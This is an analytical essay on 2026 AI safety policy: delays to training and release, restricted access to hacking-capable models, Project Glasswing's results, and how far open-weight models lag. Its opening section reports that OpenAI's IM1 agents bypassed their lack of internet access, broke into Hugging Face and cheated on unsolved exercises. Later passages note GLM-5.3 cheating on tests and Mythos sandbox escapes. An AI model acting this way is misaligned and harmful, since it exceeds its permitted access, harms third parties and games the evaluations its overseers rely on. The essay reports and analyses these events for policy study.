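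In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of 898 exercises, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. It ran many copies of each model as agents that worked through the exercises on their own. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but they got around the barriers, shared their discoveries with one another and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Some broke into Hugging Face. Of the exercises the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, which suggests that they turned to cheating where honest attempts kept failing.

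Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July and made its involvement public on 21 July.

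OpenAI therefore controlled who could use IM1 but did not know what IM1 was doing. In late May, one of its teams had already seen an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not learn how significant this was, and testing resumed.

The two companies' accounts show that an unreleased model could compromise a real company with no human directing the attack. OpenAI (2026) first called IM1 a "pre-release model", but clarified a week later that IM1 was an internal prototype it had never planned to release.

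The accounts don't show that IM1 was far ahead of what customers could buy. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also reproduced one of the exploits, and OpenAI expected many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The accounts also don't measure how much IM1 helped OpenAI's research, so they support only part of the argument about internal use.

The reduced safeguards also complicate the comparison with a released product. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that stop customers from using the models for high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it puts around ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these exercises. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied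 it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with GLM 5.2 because safeguards on leading commercial models, from providers it does not name, blocked its requests. After switching, it finished in hours what would usually take days, and it advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. But it says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders.

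OpenAI's response slowed its research. It shut IM1 down, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Because OpenAI had stopped training, this is better evidence that dangerous capabilities were delayed than any restriction on customers. Amodei wrote in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it.

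### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Anthropic has since adopted some delays without a particular incident to prompt them. Amodei's essay of 30 November describes four separate measures:

- Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
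- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting staff use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones.

Anthropic postponed the creation of one model and paused the release of some others, but the delay of at least six weeks applies only to the first measure. Some press reports conflated the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay's passage on releases accurately but gives six weeks as the length of a pause in releasing Anthropic's latest model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the release pause. A reader of either headline could easily miss that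 Anthropic had also postponed creating a model.

The measures also affect the emergence of capabilities in different ways. Postponing pretraining directly delays whatever capabilities the next model will have. Limiting internal use, like the 14-day wait, can delay emergence indirectly by depriving researchers of the newest model's help. The pause in releases affects emergence only through revenue and user data, and Anthropic still had many other models to sell. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that all its existing models remained available and that it had released two new ones on 9 November.

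In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the essay, a reader called Archimedes questioned whether the pretraining delay was real. He or she suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to the other sacrifices Anthropic was making. Rojas reports that these include moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens had moved in recent months.

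The staff moves seem to be better evidence of a real delay, because an ordinary gap between training runs would not require a company to take so many people off its core work. But Anthropic hasn't published the schedule it would otherwise have followed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks is a true delay. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to show this, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

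Even a genuine delay to pretraining may set development back by less than its full length, because smaller-scale research continues. The essay says in a footnote that this research will let Anthropic recover "some (but far from all) of the delay". However, Amodei says he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

Other critics think the measures are too weak. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of the press coverage, quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, who called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which he presents as an experiment and a small first step, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new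 essay* (2026).

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI complained instead that Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. If so, the company may have done more to speed up the industry than six weeks can undo. Amodei answers this kind of criticism by writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts the company, but says that it sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

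Another difficulty is that Anthropic can delay only its own models. Because the gap between leading American companies is small, a six-week delay hurts Anthropic but does little to postpone the date when some company first reaches a given capability. If a rival is six weeks behind and keeps going, Anthropic's delay changes which company gets there first but hardly affects the date. A delay has more effect if rivals slow down too, as OpenAI did for its own reasons in the summer.

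### How much six weeks is worth

METR's main measure of progress, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of the size of such a delay. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Most of the tasks involve software. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

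If the length of task a model can manage doubles every 3.6 months (about 110 days), it grows by a factor of 2^(42/110), or about 1.3, in six weeks. A developer whose best model could manage 27-hour tasks would expect to have one that could manage 35-hour tasks six weeks later. If Anthropic stopped its whole programme for six weeks and then resumed at the old pace, it would remain behind its previous course by that factor. If it made up two of the six weeks, the factor would fall to about 1.2.

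The same formula gives an upper limit on the effect of the waiting periods. A complete halt of 14 days would correspond to a factor of about 1.1, and one of 60 days to about 1.5. The real effect should be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

A six-week delay to release would also put customers behind by a factor of 1.3, but it would not set the developer back, apart from any loss of revenue and user data. As progress speeds up, the same delay leaves the public further behind. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the full period it had measured. At that rate, a model kept inside a company for six months would be ahead of the public by a factor of about 1.9 when the company released it. At the November rate, the factor would be about 3.2. People who judge the state of AI by what they can buy will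 therefore underestimate it by a growing margin, even if developers don't hold their models back any longer than before.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is reassuring for the calculation above. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also bias the doubling time.

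Each doubling is also not an equal step. Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Models therefore went from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular, so a factor of 1.3 probably means something fairly consistent for today's models. But it describes software work in general, and a dangerous skill such as intrusion could advance faster or slower.

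### Faster progress alongside more restrictions

Progress sped up in 2026 while developers restricted more of their models, beginning with Mythos Preview in April. In January, METR estimated that the trend since 2023 was a doubling about every 131 days. By November, its estimate was about 110 days. The November update used new tasks, which may explain part of the change, but METR's separate study of Anthropic also found acceleration. Someone might conclude that restricting release does nothing to slow AI, or even speeds it up by leaving more chips for research.

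The correlation is weak evidence for either claim. Causation probably runs partly the other way, since greater capability leads developers to restrict their models. Growth in computing and in AI's own contribution to research could also have hidden a slowing effect, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the restrictions.

METR's trend chart plots public models by release date. When a developer holds a model back, it appears on the chart later, so progress looks slower even if nothing has changed inside the company. A burst of releases after a pause could likewise look like a sudden acceleration in research.

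The restrictions barely tested whether lost sales slow research. In autumn 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and two more models in November, and it raised $81 billion from investors. The year's record suggests that restrictions on this scale are not enough to stop progress. Testing whether stricter ones would slow it would require a developer to keep its main products off the market long enough to reduce its spending on chips.

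## How developers restrict access, and what Project Glasswing achieved

If restricting access to a model does little to slow its successors, the case for restricting it depends on what defenders achieve in the extra time. Most of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations. These organisations have found far more flaws than they are known to have fixed, and Anthropic's counts don't cover whether users have installed the fixes.

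### From GPT-2 to safety frameworks

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. It released larger versions during the year and the full weights on 5 November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 mainly by model size. It gave some research and security partners the larger versions early, but it then released each version to everyone, and by the end it had published the weights. Developers now stage releases mainly by choosing which users get access first, and they usually keep the weights of the strongest American models private. Developers also now test for specific dangers, whereas in 2019 OpenAI was largely guessing what the dangers were.

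Leading developers set out how they will respond to such tests in a safety framework, a document that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the precautions each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself, and has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for hacking if, for example, it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

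The tests are rarely conclusive, so developers sometimes act before they are sure. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as having High hacking capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. OpenAI announced its pilot scheme for vetted defenders the same month.

Older versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched each level of capability with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, so it added filters against such requests and tightened the security of the model's weights.

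Anthropic's original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outstrips safety procedures. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

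Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a published roadmap for safety work, risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also includes industry-wide recommendations and an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors. According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the risk reports come every three to six months. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

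In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the older policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York then put into law. Anthropic still postponed pretraining its next model in November after dropping its promise of hard barriers, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting when it will stop, or for complaining if it doesn't.

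According to hugobowne's *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, not because the Responsible Scaling Policy required it. So the best-known restriction of 2026 was a judgment by Anthropic's leaders, made outside the framework that was supposed to govern such decisions. A developer's framework is therefore a poor guide to which models it will hold back.

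### How Project Glasswing worked

A draft blog post leaked before the launch because of human error, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic made the official announcement on 7 April 2026 and published a 244-page system card with it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling.

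In the system card, Anthropic gave test results as its reason for caution. Mythos Preview solved every exercise in Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems, so Cybench can no longer measure improvement. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, up from 0.67. The largest change was in exploiting flaws. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In 72.4% of cases, it could run any code on the target.

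Outside testers also found a large improvement. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that no earlier model had completed both of its cyber ranges, which simulate multi-step attacks.

The launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

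Partners could use the model for work that resembles an attack, such as simulated break-ins, because defenders need to do such work too. Anthropic ran classifiers to detect misuse but did not use them to block partners' requests. Safety therefore depended mostly on which users Anthropic chose and how quickly it noticed if one misbehaved or lost control of an account.

The restriction soon failed. In April Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said it was investigating. This was less serious than a theft of the weights, which would have been irreversible, because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. But the unauthorised access weakens the assumption that restricting a model gives defenders sole use of it. Each organisation that joins adds accounts, staff and contractors through which outsiders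 can gain access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) nevertheless announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the scheme, after White House officials had objected to an earlier plan for expansion. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people, and it required each to meet its security standards before joining. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools. With some 200 members, the scheme could help the rest only by fixing software that they also use.

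### One model in two versions

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, it launched two versions of a successor. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 was available only to vetted users.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a way to make the model broadly available while blocking "dual-use cyber work", which could serve either attack or defence. Customers could use Fable 5 for ordinary programming, research or writing. The arrangement has continued with later models, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* refers to a single system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved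 Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November version was better at finding flaws and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of its closed environments.

Splitting a model in this way removes much of the commercial cost of restriction, because the developer withholds one kind of use instead of the whole product. However, while an attacker had to obtain an account to use Mythos Preview, anyone can open one for Fable 5, so the protection fails if someone gets round the safeguards.

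The safeguards also block many legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its general models refuse most security work, and that it is still trying to reduce mistaken refusals of secure coding. A small firm that wants to test its own network therefore has to apply for vetted access or find another model.

In August Anthropic began offering a third route, which gives customers the results of the model's work without letting them instruct it freely. A business can have Mythos 5 scan its own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it can't ask for an attack program. Security vendors can build Mythos 5 into their products on the same terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that most people still have no direct access to the model. This route suits small hospitals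 and water utilities better than an invitation to Glasswing would. Still, a list of flaws is useful to an attacker who has stolen a company's code, so the provider has to check who owns the code it scans.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI has used a similar division since the spring, with stricter general models and more permissive ones for verified defenders. On 30 April, Anthropic opened a code scanner based on Claude Opus 4.7 to business customers. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to selected defenders, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). OpenAI had initially used published criteria to decide who got access, while Anthropic had started with a short list of organisations.

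By October Anthropic had moved towards OpenAI's approach. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, sets out the three tiers of its new programme:

- Defense covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Open-source maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply.
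- Red Team adds authorised simulated attacks, and only organisations can apply.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government, and Glasswing's existing members move here.

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1. Members give up some privacy and convenience for this access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the programme, explains that they must let Anthropic retain their data. Defense users must also adopt a phishing-resistant sign-in method by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, the passwords that let programs call a model. These rules address the kind of failure that occurred with Mythos Preview in April. But mandatory retention may deter the defenders who handle the most sensitive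 material. After a break-in, Hugging Face valued being able to keep attack data on its own machines.

### Found, confirmed, patched and installed

Anthropic publishes two sets of results, which people often mix up. One comes from its own scans of open-source software, the free code on which much of the internet depends. The other comes from a survey of Glasswing partners, most of which scanned code they own. In both cases, finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone confirms that it is real, someone writes a patch, and users install it.

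| Stage | Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | Glasswing partners, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 candidates | No separate count |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | At least 129,000 |
| Patched | 629 | No total |
| Installed by users | No count | No count |

The partners' figure looks far more impressive but is harder to check. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered the survey. Reuters did not report a corresponding number of patches, but it did report that more than 33,000 flaws, including some from Anthropic's own scans, were rated critical or high severity.

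In May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Six outside security firms try to reproduce each candidate and judge how serious it is before a report goes to the software's maintainers. By November the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without that check, some of them at the maintainers' request. Roughly 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by the firms nor sent directly to maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*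 (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck and offers regular scans to projects that volunteer.

Patching has also lagged behind reporting. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to work through the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog grew throughout the period, but it is smaller than 4,458 because some reports are mistaken or repeat known flaws, and some maintainers publish fixes without telling anyone.

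Many of the maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic in May that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Flaws are repaired much faster when the people who find them also own the code. Businesses used Anthropic's code scanner to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over 20 times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of at the time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort on Anthropic's own systems. The scanner ran on Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so at least some of this work depended less on access to a restricted model than on having staff who could apply the repairs.

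On the dashboard, "patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, and Anthropic warns that this doesn't guarantee wide installation. The delay between release and installation varies a great deal. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers, so Mozilla's 271 fixes probably reached most users quickly. But a company may run an old firewall for years without updating it because nobody wants to risk switching it off. Publishing a patch can even make that company less safe for a time, since attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong.

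Anthropic (2026) wrote in October, when it launched a wider defence programme, that partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The new programme sends engineers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, which addresses the stages where Glasswing had stalled.

### Whether the restriction was marketing

Glasswing brought Anthropic a lot of attention in the year it went public, and some security specialists think that was its purpose. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls it "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complains that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

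The most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), he counts only 217 fixes in the ledger Anthropic publishes alongside its dashboard. Poireault (2026) brought that figure to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

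The figure of 217 is probably too low. Garrity had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed, though a catalogue entry doesn't always mean a patch exists. He also writes that Anthropic fixed just 15 more flaws between September and November, but the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger is updated in occasional large batches, which may explain the difference. Anthropic still deserves criticism for publishing two totals that don't agree. Garrity (2026) had already pointed out this problem in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

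Garrity's evidence on quality is stronger. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic's announcements of thousands of serious flaws often relied on Claude's own severity estimates, so the true number may be much lower. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos and could confirm only one as a security flaw. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanning service that curl published, the project had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine.

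Garrity also doubts Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger contains over 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. The duplicates, at least, don't contradict the figure, because Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug exists, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The percentage is a fair measure of how often the model's findings are real, but it overstates how much maintainers learn from them. For example, VulnCheck mentions that the security company Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it.

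Several facts suggest that Glasswing was more than marketing. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mozilla had their own reasons to test the model carefully, and both found a large improvement. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping its best model off the market for two months. It also gave away access through $100 million in credits, though these cost it less than their face value and may have won it some loyal customers. Anthropic has also published the discouraging numbers that its critics use.

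Schneier and Anthropic may disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, and says that Mythos Preview was better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at turning flaws into attacks. The tests support this fairly well. They give much less support to the impression, common in the press in April, that only Mythos could find such flaws or that finding them would secure the world's software. Anthropic could have exaggerated a real danger, and it had commercial reasons to do so. By August it was selling scans by Mythos 5 at its standard rates.

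### Records that would show protection

Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the flaws were of little use to them. But the number would also be low if the defence had succeeded and maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws anyway, so a low number is weak evidence for either view.

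The most useful evidence would be records of what share of affected machines had installed each important patch after a week, a month and six months. Companies whose software updates itself, such as browser makers, already have this information. For routers, firewalls and industrial equipment, researchers could estimate it by scanning the internet for old versions. The dates matter as much as the totals, because the head start does not help a machine that is patched only after attackers have a comparable model.

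Anthropic's ledger could provide a second kind of evidence. For each finding it lists a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. Changing the text would change the code, so when Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that the text is unchanged. If attackers exploit a new flaw, investigators could then check whether Anthropic had already found it, whether a patch existed and whether the victims had installed it. Over many attacks, this would show at which stage the defence usually failed. Investigators could start with one of Garrity's two cases, a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost.

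The ledger so far covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings. The date of each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. The hash therefore proves that Anthropic knew of a finding by the day the hash was published, but not that it knew any earlier. Updating the ledger promptly would fix this with little effort.

Neither record would show how many attacks Glasswing prevented. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the number of successful break-ins at member organisations with the number at similar organisations that had no access. A simple comparison would make the scheme look worse than it was, because Anthropic chose members partly for their importance, which also makes them attractive targets. It would be better to compare the first members with the roughly 150 that joined in June, about two months later, and had presumably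 been doing similar work without the model until then. If early access protected its users, the first group should have suffered fewer serious break-ins during those two months, relative to the newcomers, than its earlier record would predict. Insurers and national cybersecurity agencies may hold enough data to attempt this, but serious break-ins are so rare that two months may be too short to show a difference.

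## How soon others match a restricted model

Defenders lose their head start once attackers can get a model about as good as the restricted one. In 2026, open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to reach the hacking skill of the best closed models. Rival American companies caught up sooner, and for some tasks an adequate substitute existed before the restriction began.

### How to measure a lag

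Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the formula as gap = D − T, where D is the release date of the later model and T is the date when a closed model first reached its score. In June 2026, for example, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that level.

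By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A developer that restricts its best model wants to know how long an open-weight model will take to get from 51 to 60, but nobody can measure that until one reaches 60. Using the 3.4-month lag as a forecast assumes that followers will take as long to match the newest advance as they took to match earlier ones.

### The main estimates

The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Researchers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those needing only a general technical background to those suited to someone with ten years in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier.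 The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the gap with Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

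The American testing office, then called CAISI, reached a similar result for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6. CAISI combines several tests into one scale, on which a model 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

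Estimates for general ability vary more. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It had earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three.

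On Epoch AI's scales, open-weight models lag further behind closed ones at hacking than in general. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model after GLM-5.2, with the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. On CAISI's scales, however, GLM-5.2 lagged less at hacking than in general. These results differ enough that a plan that works only if the lag is six months rather than four is fragile.

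The newest result suggests that the lag has stayed about the same. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with better defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is about four months to the hosted version and five to the weights.

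### What the scores leave out

A model can answer questions about hacking well without being good at hacking. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that worried many policymakers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that it scored over 90% on hard questions about offensive hacking. No closed model could have scored much higher. But when AISI gave open-weight models practical tasks that year, it found that they were well behind closed models.

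Rankings of general ability can mislead in the same way. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one comparison of web programming when it was released in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far below the leading American models at hacking. On a set of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models built exploits that could run any code for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security, likewise reports no verified successes on its hardest set.

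Developers can also train a model for the kind of test it will face. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. But CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have leaked into its training data.

Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83% Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The practice may have taught GLM-5.3 a real skill, but CyberGym no longer distinguishes well between the best models because they all score near its ceiling. Another reason for caution is that the model broke its instructions in some of Irregular's other tests, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

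These estimates compare release dates, so they leave out models that developers never release, such as OpenAI's IM1. An open-weight model that is five months behind the best public model may be further behind the best model inside a laboratory.

### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

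Most of these tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into an attack. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity, although maintainers have since disputed many of Claude's severity ratings.

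Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for one task but not for another, which matters for the length of the restriction. In April, attackers probably had usable substitutes for finding flaws, but they had to wait for ones that could build sophisticated exploits.

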